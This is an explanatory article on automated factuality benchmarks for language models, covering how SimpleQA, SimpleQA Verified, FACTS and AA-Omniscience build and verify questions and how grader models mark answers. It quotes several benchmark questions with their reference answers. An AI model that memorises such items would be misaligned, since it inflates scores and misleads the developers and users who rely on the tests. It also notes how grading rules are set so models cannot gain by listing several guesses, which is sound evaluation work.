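# Automated factuality test suites in AI development: what they catch and what they miss

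## What is an automated factuality suite, and what kinds of factual error can it test?

An automated factuality suite is a fixed set of tests that measures how often a language model's statements are factually correct. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers run factuality suites during training and before release, and outside groups run them on the finished products. A typical suite has a thousand to several thousand questions. A script sends each question to the model, and a second language model, the grader, marks the response, usually by comparing it with an answer that people checked beforehand. No human has to read the responses, so a developer can repeat the whole test every time the model changes.

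The grader needs a reference to check answers against, which limits what a suite can test. It can compare a name, date or number with a stored answer, or a summary with its source document. There is much less to check against for predictions, matters of taste and questions on which good sources disagree, so suites mostly leave those out.

### Training, and where fluent falsehoods come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages in building a language model. In the first, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result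 is a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't yet work well as an assistant.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it further on chosen datasets and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification.

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They can test any checkpoint and plot the scores against training progress. *How2Everything* (2026) used this method with a test of how-to instructions rather than a factuality suite. One version of the open model OLMo 2 scored 0.09 at training step 9,000 and 10.43 at the end of pre-training, some 920,000 steps later. A further stage between pre-training and post-training raised its score to 22.29.

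None of this training requires the model to look anything up. Pre-training rewards likely continuations, which can be false. One cause is the training text, which passes its errors and outdated information on to the model, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, points out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true.

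Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a birthday as their standard example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In an earlier version of the work, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Models easily learn the format of a birthday because it recurs everywhere. But the date follows no pattern, so a model that was trained on it once or never has nothing to generalise from.

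The formal argument turns on a sorting task. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Now mix valid statements from the training text half and half with random errors, and try to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the sorter: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

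err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements that the sorter gets wrong. The term δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the probability threshold and how often the training text contains them. It is a weak measure of calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and ordinary pre-training pushes it towards zero. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, since every correct date has 364 wrong ones. That leaves the first term, so a model that can't sort true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones.

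The same work derives a rule of thumb that, for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pre-training should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear repeatedly in the training text.

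This result applies to base models in a stylised setting, and it doesn't make falsehoods inevitable in a finished product. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. Post-training can make a model give that answer more often, and developers have to measure how much more often.

### Hallucination, and a dispute about the word

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a public summary of the 2025 work, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models." Tests that supply a document need a slightly wider definition that covers any false or unsupported statement a model presents as fact. A model that lacks the answer can instead decline to give one, which is called abstention.

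*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition of "hallucination", limiting it to output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text in front of it, and treats factuality as a separate problem. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If it answers "Tokyo", it is wrong, but the answer agrees with its training data and so isn't a hallucination under this definition. If a model describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, that is a hallucination under this definition and broader ones.

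The distinction helps developers choose a fix, since they can correct the Olympics answer with newer information but should train the model to abstain on the bookshop question. But it is hard for outsiders to apply, because few people can inspect a commercial model's training data. A factuality suite avoids this problem by comparing responses with an external source, so it gives the outdated answer and the invented one the same mark.

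### From memory, from a document, from the web

What a factuality test measures depends heavily on where the model is supposed to get its facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google suite with separate parts for the three main sources and a fourth for questions about images.

Some tests measure parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its trained weights, without a search tool or a text to consult. One FACTS question is "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song", and the answer is Tommy Morgan. The typical error is a wrong name given with full confidence.

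Answering from a supplied document tests grounding, which means that the document supports every claim in the response. In one FACTS example, the model receives a text on how American courts have treated federal prosecutions over medical marijuana, and the user asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" A model can fail such a test by relying on its knowledge of the world. Bang and colleagues illustrate this with a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model asked where the games took place according to the document fails if it answers "Paris", even though that is true. A response that repeats a mistake in the document passes, which is easy to forget when reading a grounding score.

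In tests that use web search, the model has to find the facts before stating them. One FACTS question asks for the earliest released film written by the person who created the television series *The Sopranos*; the answer is *Grave of the Vampire*. The model must identify the creator, find his films and compare their release dates, and a mistake at any step leads to a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues give every model the same search engine, so that differences in score come from the models.

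A model's skill at one of these tasks is a poor guide to its skill at another. The percentages below are the shares of responses from four models available in late 2025 that FACTS graders marked as accurate.

| Model | From memory | From a document | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 36.2 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 62.1 | 73.2 |

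The columns use different questions, so comparing one model's three scores means little. Comparing models within a column is fairer, and their ranking changes a good deal from column to column. OpenAI's o3 beats Claude 4.5 Opus by more than 26 points when answering from memory, but loses by almost as much when answering from a supplied document. Claude abstained more often on the memory questions, but that explains only part of the gap, because o3 still led by 58.2% to 35.5% on the questions each model attempted.

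### One question's way through SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions to be answered from memory. One of the questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The dataset stores it with a reference answer, "Michio Sugeno", and links to web pages that support that answer. The grader marks the response against the reference answer. A question that comes with its answer and supporting evidence is a source-linked question.

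The model under test receives only the question. Suppose it responds, "The 2010 award went to Michio Sugeno." The script passes the question, the reference answer and this response to the grader, along with written marking instructions. The grader returns A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted, and it gives this response an A.

A response that names somebody else is graded B. So is one that names Sugeno but adds that it may have been another person, because SimpleQA's rules count a contradiction of the reference answer as an error even when the response hedges it. A response that says "I don't know" or suggests searching the web is graded C. Naming the winner from another year and making up a person both get a B, so the grades alone don't show a developer which of these errors made a score fall.

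The script does this for every question and turns the letters into percentages. A single question changes a total by about 0.02 percentage points. When Wei and colleagues ran the test in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% correct and 60.8% incorrect, and left 1.0% unattempted. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% correct and 36.1% incorrect, and left 35.0% unattempted. Since GPT-4o gave more correct answers but also far more incorrect ones, which model counts as more factual depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the percentages alone don't determine that.

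### History: the question sets before SimpleQA

Researchers were testing factual recall automatically well before ChatGPT. Two standard question sets were TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019). By 2024 both were saturated, meaning leading models answered so many questions correctly that the scores no longer showed which model was better.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests for a different kind of error, falsehoods that people often repeat and that models can therefore learn from their training text. It has 817 questions in 38 categories. The writers tested some of the questions on a target model, then used what they learned to write the other 380 without testing them. Bang and colleagues later found that the questions had entered models' training data, that some of the reference answers were wrong and that the scoring penalised models too heavily. A high TruthfulQA score today is weak evidence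 that a model is truthful.

SimpleQA therefore includes only questions that at least one of several existing OpenAI models had answered incorrectly. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 42.7% correct. Gemini 3 Pro has since scored 71% on the same questions, according to Kalai and colleagues. Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers and a great deal of repetition in the set, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*.

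### Public benchmarks and internal suites

All of these are public benchmarks, which means that anyone can download at least some of the questions and a paper explains how each test works. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, for example, lists SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS suite among the company's published tests. FACTS also has a private split, whose questions are unpublished, and Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, runs the models on it.

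A developer's internal suite is the set of tests it assembles to inform its own decisions. The suite may include public benchmarks, altered versions of them and questions the developer has kept private. Little is known about these suites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evaluation among the parts of AI development on which public knowledge is limited, and acknowledges that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding information. Most evidence about how factuality suites behave therefore comes from public ones, and internal suites may not behave the same way.

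One exception is *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, which describes a development suite of 43 tasks. One part of the suite guides low-compute decisions on small models, and another guides decisions about the final pre-training run. The tasks cover general skills such as mathematics and coding, so the suite is broader than a factuality suite, but it shows how a developer uses test scores to guide development. The team also kept four benchmarks out of that process, to guard against a model that was good at the development tests and little else. This risk, that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it, is known as Goodhart's law.

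## How are questions built from sources, and how are their answers checked?

An automated grader can't be more reliable than the reference answer it works from. If that answer is wrong, the grader marks correct responses wrong and accepts those that repeat the mistake. SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified, FACTS and AA-Omniscience guard against this in different ways. OpenAI paid people to write and check every SimpleQA question, while a language model wrote, revised and filtered all of AA-Omniscience.

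### SimpleQA: one person asks, another answers

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write short questions, each with an answer and a link to a page that supported it. Each question had to be specific enough to have exactly one right answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" fails because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so the trainer would need to ask "which city" instead.

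The answer also had to stay the same over time. Meredith's partner in the drama *Grey's Anatomy* can change with each new season, so a question about him has to name the season. Wei and colleagues didn't let trainers add "as of 2023" instead, because they thought it would make the questions contrived.

While writing a question, the trainer saw how four OpenAI models answered it and graded each response. If none of the four was wrong, the trainer had to write a different question. For most of the project, all four were GPT-4 models from various dates. Near the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in some slightly easier questions that smaller models could get right.

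A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and judged whether the question had a single answer that wouldn't change. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers disagreed or the second trainer saw a problem. They also required the trainers' links, two to four in all, to come from at least two website domains.

The blind second answer is probably the most valuable of these checks. Someone who hasn't seen the proposed answer has to find the fact from scratch and is unlikely to misread a page in the same way as the first person, whereas someone who has seen it can stop at the first page that agrees. The two-domain rule is weaker than it sounds, because websites copy from each other. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so a second site that had taken its facts from Wikipedia would have satisfied the rule without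 independently confirming the answer.

### Where the 3% error estimate comes from

Once the dataset was complete, a third trainer answered a random sample of 1,000 questions. The grader marked 944 of these answers as matching the reference answer and 56 as not matching. Wei and colleagues checked the 56 by hand. In 15 cases the grader was wrong and the answers did match. In seven the third trainer had answered incompletely, for instance by giving only a year when the question required a month and year. In six the trainer had contradicted the source they cited. The remaining 28 questions, or 2.8% of the sample, had real problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) rounds this to 3%. At the 2.8% rate, the whole dataset would contain about 120 such questions.

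Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. On others, reputable sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do about the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Others had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

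With 28 faults in a sample of 1,000, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 2% to 4%. The rate could also be higher because the estimate assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer from the third trainer as a match, and nobody read the 944 matches to verify this. The check also measures only whether people agree, so a question would count as sound even if all three trainers relied on the same mistaken Wikipedia article.

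Still, 3% is low for a benchmark. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review of widely used tests in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in a set of mathematics questions to 42% in GSM8K.

The 3% of questions that are faulty matter more as models improve, because they can make up a larger share of the errors models appear to make. They made little difference to GPT-4o's score in 2024, when it got about 61% of SimpleQA wrong. For a model that missed only 10% of the questions, they could account for nearly a third of its apparent errors.

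### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

For Google's SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues tried to clean up the dataset in stages and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each one. The F-score combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly every question, so its F-score is close to its percentage of correct answers.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
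|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources (answers other than numbers) | 1,117 | 56.1 |
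| Resolve conflicting sources (numbers) | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for some numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that three leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first three cuts deal with repetition. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, eight about the codes of Indian vehicle-registration offices, and seven about which episode of *South Park* something happens in. Haas and colleagues suspect that the trainers' incentives led to this repetition, since someone who had found a long list of obscure facts might go back to it for more questions. The Colombian questions alone made up 2.7% of the dataset, so a model that had learned that list could gain almost three points.

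To find near-duplicates, the team first turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for pairs with a similarity above 0.77. They then checked the questions for exact word matches and reviewed the closest pairs by hand. From the Colombian group, they kept a question about Tipacoque. These steps removed 1,662 questions and changed Gemini's score by less than a point, so the repetition apparently had little effect on this model's score.

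Haas and colleagues next removed 809 questions, regardless of quality, because their links led to publishers that had restricted crawling by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Publishers set these restrictions in robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers what they may collect, and can use them to stop AI developers from training on their pages. Removing the questions is a reasonable courtesy to the publishers, but it may tilt the test towards facts that models have had more chance to learn. Gemini's score rose by only 0.6 points, so the tilt looks small, at least for Gemini.

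Balancing the set removed another 637 questions. Nearly a third of SimpleQA's answers were dates and another quarter were people's names, so a model that was bad at dates lost points repeatedly for the same weakness.

Haas and colleagues then used several models with web search, together with the original links, to look for sources that disagreed. They corrected some answers and links. They removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or had more than one supported answer, and 44 whose sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the stored answer. The removed questions made up 12% of the 1,218 left at that point, four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the team had already been favouring difficult questions, and a question with a wrong reference answer looks very difficult.

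For other numbers, they rewrote the reference answer to accept a range. SimpleQA gave the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 as 8,282. The new rules accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333, previously marked wrong, now counts as right. Small counts must still match exactly, while answers for very large quantities can be off by about 5%. It is debatable whether a near miss should count as knowing a fact, especially as one of the affected questions asks for "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle. Accepting ranges added 1.9 points to Gemini's score, though the model was unchanged and no questions were removed.

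Gemini's score had by now risen from 54.0% to 58.4% because the team had removed or corrected questions that unfairly counted against it. Cleaning had also made the test easier, and Haas and colleagues wanted to leave developers room to improve, so they dropped 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly. Gemini's score then fell to 55.6%, although the model had not changed. The dropped questions account for the fall. A score of 58.4% on 1,073 questions means about 627 correct answers, and removing 73 of those leaves 554 out of 1,000, or 55.4%, close to the reported score.

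### What it costs to keep only the hard questions

All four projects in this section used some form of adversarial selection, which means keeping only the questions that certain existing models get wrong. The purpose is to keep a new test from saturating, as TriviaQA and Natural Questions had by 2024.

The drawback is that the score no longer reflects accuracy on ordinary questions. The Decoder (2024), an AI news site, corrected its report on SimpleQA two days after publication because the writer had taken the low scores as a measure of how often models get facts right in general. A model that gets 40% on SimpleQA may well do far better on the questions people usually ask.

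The score also depends on which models were used to filter the questions. Suppose that models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and that 45 of these are the same questions. If the test keeps only the 40 questions that A got wrong, A scores zero. B answered 15 of them correctly, so it scores 37.5%, even though the two models did equally well on the full set.

A newer model built from A would probably inherit some of the same gaps. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) supports this with experiments that filtered test sets using models of different strengths. Stronger filters lowered every model's score. A model that came from the same pretrained model as the filter usually fell several places in the ranking. The language models of 2021 were much weaker than today's, but the mechanism does not depend on that.

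SimpleQA's filter was fairly mild, because a question could get in if just one of the four GPT responses was wrong. Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models to see whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer questions right than GPT-4o, which suggests that the set is hard for models in general. Of the questions each model attempted, however, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. That could be because the filter put GPT-4o at a disadvantage or because Claude skipped the questions it was least sure of, and these figures don't show which.

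Haas and colleagues ran 13 models on both SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified with the same grader. Three scored significantly lower on the new set: GPT-4o by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.4. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to filter the questions, and the two Claude models come from the same developer as another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. We would expect these drops if filtering lowers the scores of the filter models and those related to them. Google's models fit this pattern less well. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the third filter model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point. The other changes to the dataset also affect these comparisons, so the filter may explain only part of the drop.

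A test can be made harder without changing much how it ranks models. *MMGist* (2026), a test of models that handle images as well as text, began with 23,250 questions, of which its makers kept 7,262. They mostly removed questions that models could answer without really using the image, or that were already too easy to be informative. Average scores across 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.98) and the gap between the best and worst models widened. The effect on rankings seems to depend on which questions a filter removes. Removing questions that nearly all models get right lowers every model's score by about the same amount, whereas removing those that a particular model gets right lowers the scores of that model and its relatives the most.

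### Hard questions and wrong reference answers

Adversarial selection also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers and a model correctly answers 60% of the other 970, it will fail 388 of those. It will also fail all 30 faulty questions, unless some of its answers happen to match the wrong reference answers. Keeping only the failed questions therefore raises the faulty share from 3% to about 7%.

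Auditors can use agreement among models to find reference answers that may be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, flagged questions on which at least half the models gave the same answer and the reference answer was different. A version of GPT-5.4 with web search, restricted to authoritative cybersecurity sources, then judged the reference answer wrong in 23.8% of the flagged cases and right in 65.4%. In most of the rest, the evidence was unclear. Agreement among models is therefore useful for choosing which questions to check, but not for deciding which answer is right. Replacing the reference answers with the models' majority answers would have introduced far more errors than it fixed.

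The 23.8% applies only to the flagged questions, not to the tests as a whole. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but been marked wrong on. Errors cluster among such questions, so searching there is efficient, but the test's overall error rate remains unknown. The researchers also left unchanged roughly 95 questions on which a capable system disagreed with the reference answer, because they couldn't prove the reference answer wrong. Estimating the error rate of a whole dataset requires checking a random sample, as OpenAI did.

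If a team checks answers before filtering out easy questions, it can underestimate the finished test's error rate, because filtering can concentrate the errors. OpenAI collected its blind second answers and ran its random check after models had filtered out the easy questions, so its 3% estimate includes any such increase.

### FACTS: search queries and machine-made puzzles

SimpleQA's trainers wrote whatever questions they could think of. For FACTS Parametric, the part of Google's suite that tests answers from memory, Cheng and colleagues wanted facts that people look for, so they started from questions that reflect the interests of many users. Some still read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas). Popular subjects tend to be easy, so the team picked the least common of the eligible topics. Language models then screened out questions that lacked a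 single, short and stable answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, proposed an answer to each remaining question. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if the search results included a Wikipedia page that supported the proposed answer. They chose Wikipedia because developers almost certainly train on it. If a model fails such a question, the fact was probably in its training data and the model failed to retain or recall it. This is more useful to know than that the training data left out some obscure website.

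The team then tested the questions without search on five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and kept only the questions that all five missed. It used open models to keep the filter separate from the commercial models it planned to test. This rule is much stricter than SimpleQA's, which required only one failure in four. But at this stage, a response counted as correct only if it matched Gemini's proposed answer. If Gemini was wrong and an open model was right, the open model was marked wrong and the question could pass the filter.

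To catch those cases, three human annotators checked each question. Unlike SimpleQA's second trainer, they saw the proposed answer and a link, but they were told to search the web more widely instead of trusting the link. They rated an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if the sources were divided. They also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact; otherwise, the question was removed. When an annotator suggested a simple correction, a new annotator made the final decision. This process produced 2,104 questions, half of them public.

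FACTS Search needed questions that are hard to answer without looking things up. Its 1,884 questions come from four sources:

- People wrote 328 questions whose answers don't appear on the first page of search results or anywhere on the web word for word. They checked that Gemini 1.5, the Gemini model available at the time, failed them even with search.
- Another 932 began as simple questions about obscure subjects on Wikipedia. The team replaced the subject with a description from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts and the links between them. "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" becomes a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse, which takes two steps to answer.
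- For 268 more, Gemini read several related Wikipedia articles and wrote a question that needs facts from more than one of them. A second automated check discarded questions that the articles didn't fully support, and a further filter removed those that Gemini could answer with search.
- The last 356 chain together common queries to the Knowledge Graph. "Films that actor X appeared in" and "publication date of film X" combine into a question about when the actor's first film came out.

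The machine-made questions can be very artificial. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers, identified only by their fights and appearances at the Olympics in the 1960s (the answer is 5821). Users are unlikely to ask a chatbot this, but it tests whether a model can find three separate facts and keep track of them all.

Three people checked every question and answer using Google search. All three had to agree that the answer was correct, was the only acceptable one and was unlikely to change within five years. Finally, the team dropped any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search.

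### AA-Omniscience: a model writes the questions

Writing questions by hand is slow and expensive, and few trainers could write a good one about contract law or JavaScript. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, therefore automated the job. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 turns facts from authoritative sources, such as a programming language's official documentation, into questions. It then revises or discards its own drafts, and people only review and validate the result.

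Examples of the revision step show the problems that tend to arise when a model writes questions from a source text. One draft asked, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases have addressed it, so the agent narrowed the question to a case that the Privy Council decided in 2020. Another draft asked which error "the example of super.prop" produces, which only someone looking at the same page would understand. The revised question asks which type of error JavaScript gives when a programmer uses the delete operator on super.prop.

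Some draft questions could not be fixed. One asked how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents a pound, and the agent dropped it as ambiguous. The agent also dropped a question about the exact date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. It has a definite answer, but it tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

The revised questions are clearly better, but revision alone can't ensure that a question has only one correct answer. The Privy Council question is sound only if exactly one of the court's 2020 cases fits the description. The source text can confirm that a particular case fits, but ruling out the others requires looking beyond that text. SimpleQA's second trainer might have found a rival answer, because that trainer started from a blank search page. An agent working from a document is less likely to find one.

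The team also tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released by Artificial Analysis in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and the company now lists 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on this version than on the original, which the company attributes to the change in the dataset, not a decline in the models. Anyone comparing scores over time needs to know which version they came from.

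### Does it help to be tested on your own model's questions?

Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the answers for FACTS Parametric, and Google's models lead its ranking. GPT-5 wrote the questions in AA-Omniscience, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might suit GPT-5 models. A test could favor the family of the model that helped build it in a few ways. If the checkers miss a wrong answer, models from the same family are more likely to repeat it. A model might also do better on questions in its own phrasing. And a question can enter FACTS Parametric only if Gemini, with search, could find an answer that Wikipedia supports, so the test excludes anything Gemini tends to miss.

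Human checking helps with the first of these problems but does little about the others. The three annotators can reject a wrong answer, but they have no way to notice a question that never reached them. Because they saw Gemini's answer before they searched, they may also have accepted some doubtful answers that a blind check would have caught.

One way to look for an effect is to compare FACTS Parametric with the original SimpleQA, whose questions and answers came from OpenAI's trainers. The table gives F-scores from Cheng and colleagues and from Haas and colleagues.

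| Model | SimpleQA | FACTS Parametric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 63.8 | +8.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 59.7 | +9.2 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 57.6 | +7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.9 | 52.5 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6 | 31.4 | +1.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 21.6 | +1.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gains about as much as GPT-5 in moving from SimpleQA to FACTS, and GPT-4.1 gains the most. Gemini models would be expected to gain more than OpenAI's if proposing the answers gave them a large advantage. The comparison is imperfect because the questions and graders differ. SimpleQA also selected questions that GPT-4 models had failed, which may have lowered OpenAI's scores there and so exaggerated their gains on FACTS. That could conceal a small advantage for Gemini, but a large one looks unlikely.

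FACTS Search may even be biased against Google's own models, because Google used them to remove easy questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did the final filtering, has the lowest accuracy of the 15 models on the leaderboard, at 60.0%, although it ranks second at answering from supplied documents. This is what one would expect if helping to choose the questions lowers a model's score, but the filter doesn't guarantee a low score, because the model filtered without search and took the test with it. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, still came first.

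The AA-Omniscience results show no obvious favouritism either. In the original tests, GPT-5 tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the most correct answers, at 39%, and Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first on the main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. GPT-5 may still have had an advantage of a few points, since nobody knows what it would have scored on questions written by another model. Jackson and colleagues suggest using several developers' models to write future questions, which would spread any advantage among them. They could also measure the advantage if each question were labelled with the model that wrote it.

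## How does a program decide whether an answer is correct?

Even with a sound reference answer, a program still has to recognise correct responses that are worded differently. The simplest method is exact matching, which accepts a response only if it repeats the reference answer almost word for word. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested this method on 141 responses that human annotators had judged right or wrong. Exact matching accepted none of the 26 wrong responses, but it also rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones. Most factuality suites therefore use a language model as the grader, which handles paraphrase better but makes its own mistakes.

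### What the grader of a short answer receives

SimpleQA's grader is given nearly a thousand words of marking instructions. It checks only whether a response agrees with the reference answer, which is much easier than checking whether the response is true. It doesn't receive the source links or search the web.

Much of the prompt consists of examples. Several concern the names of Barack Obama's children, for which the reference answer is Malia and Sasha. A response that gives both names is graded correct even if it expresses uncertainty. "Malia" on its own is incorrect, but a response that names Malia and admits not knowing the other name counts as not attempted. A response that gives no names also counts as not attempted if it mentions that Obama has two children, but it is incorrect if it mentions three.

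The grader should not mark an answer wrong for misspelling a name or omitting details that the question already supplies. If the question asks which city OpenAI has its headquarters in, "San Francisco" is enough, even though the reference answer adds "California".

Numerical answers are harder to grade. Wei and colleagues told the grader that a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is 120k, then 124k and 115k are correct and 113k is incorrect, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted. But another example in the same instructions accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73, which breaks the rule. A grader that follows the rule will mark such a response incorrect, while one that follows the example will mark it correct.

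### Responses that confuse the grader

While building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues looked for responses that this grader marked inconsistently. They collected responses from several models and ran the grader ten times on each one, at a setting that makes its output highly random. Then they read the responses whose grades varied the most.

Some of these answers were right but went beyond the question. Asked who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he stayed in office until May 1950. Others gave a number that was nearly right. One model answered that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon classified three stars a minute by 1913, or 180 an hour, while the reference answer was 200 an hour.

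With other responses, it was unclear whether the model had attempted the question. In one, the model said it had found no Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán who was born in 1988, and suggested that his name might be slightly different. In another, asked how many years Burt, a character in the television series *Severance*, had worked in his department, the model replied that the series never gives an exact number. The reference answer is seven. That reply could be read as a polite refusal or as a false statement about the series, so two careful people might well mark it differently.

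Haas and colleagues' new instructions, which are about 15% longer, settle many of these cases. Many reference numbers now have an acceptable range, so the grader can judge near misses by whether they fall within it. The grader considers only the part of the response that directly answers the question, so the length of Sri Prakasa's term no longer matters. The prompt also has more examples of evasive replies that count as not attempted.

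The rule for responses with several candidate answers changed too. One example response offers three pairs of names for Obama's children, including the right pair, and doesn't choose between them. The original instructions mark it incorrect, and the new ones mark it not attempted. Haas and colleagues wanted to prevent models from gaining by listing guesses, and their rule does that. But it also removes the penalty for listing them, because the response now gets the same grade as "I don't know", even though it could easily give a user a false belief.

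If the grader ignores additional information, a response can surround the right name with invented details and still count as correct. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's weights, uses SimpleQA with much shorter instructions that fail a response for adding a false claim. But its grader also receives only the reference answer, so it would have to rely on what it learned in training to detect most such claims. Anyone comparing SimpleQA scores from different papers should check which instructions the grader followed, because they help determine what counts as correct.

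FACTS Parametric keeps SimpleQA's three grades and adds a fourth, "unknown", for cases where the grader can't determine whether the response matches the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every response three times, and the suite averages the results. According to Cheng and colleagues, the extra label makes grading more accurate, but it may also make scores slightly too low. When Feng and colleagues gave several graders the option "cannot judge", 79% to 89% of the responses given that label were correct. FACTS counts only responses graded correct towards accuracy, so if its "unknown" responses are similar, most of them should have earned credit.

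### How often short-answer graders are wrong

Wei and colleagues informally checked 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, similarly found that its grader agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of responses to factual questions with a single answer.

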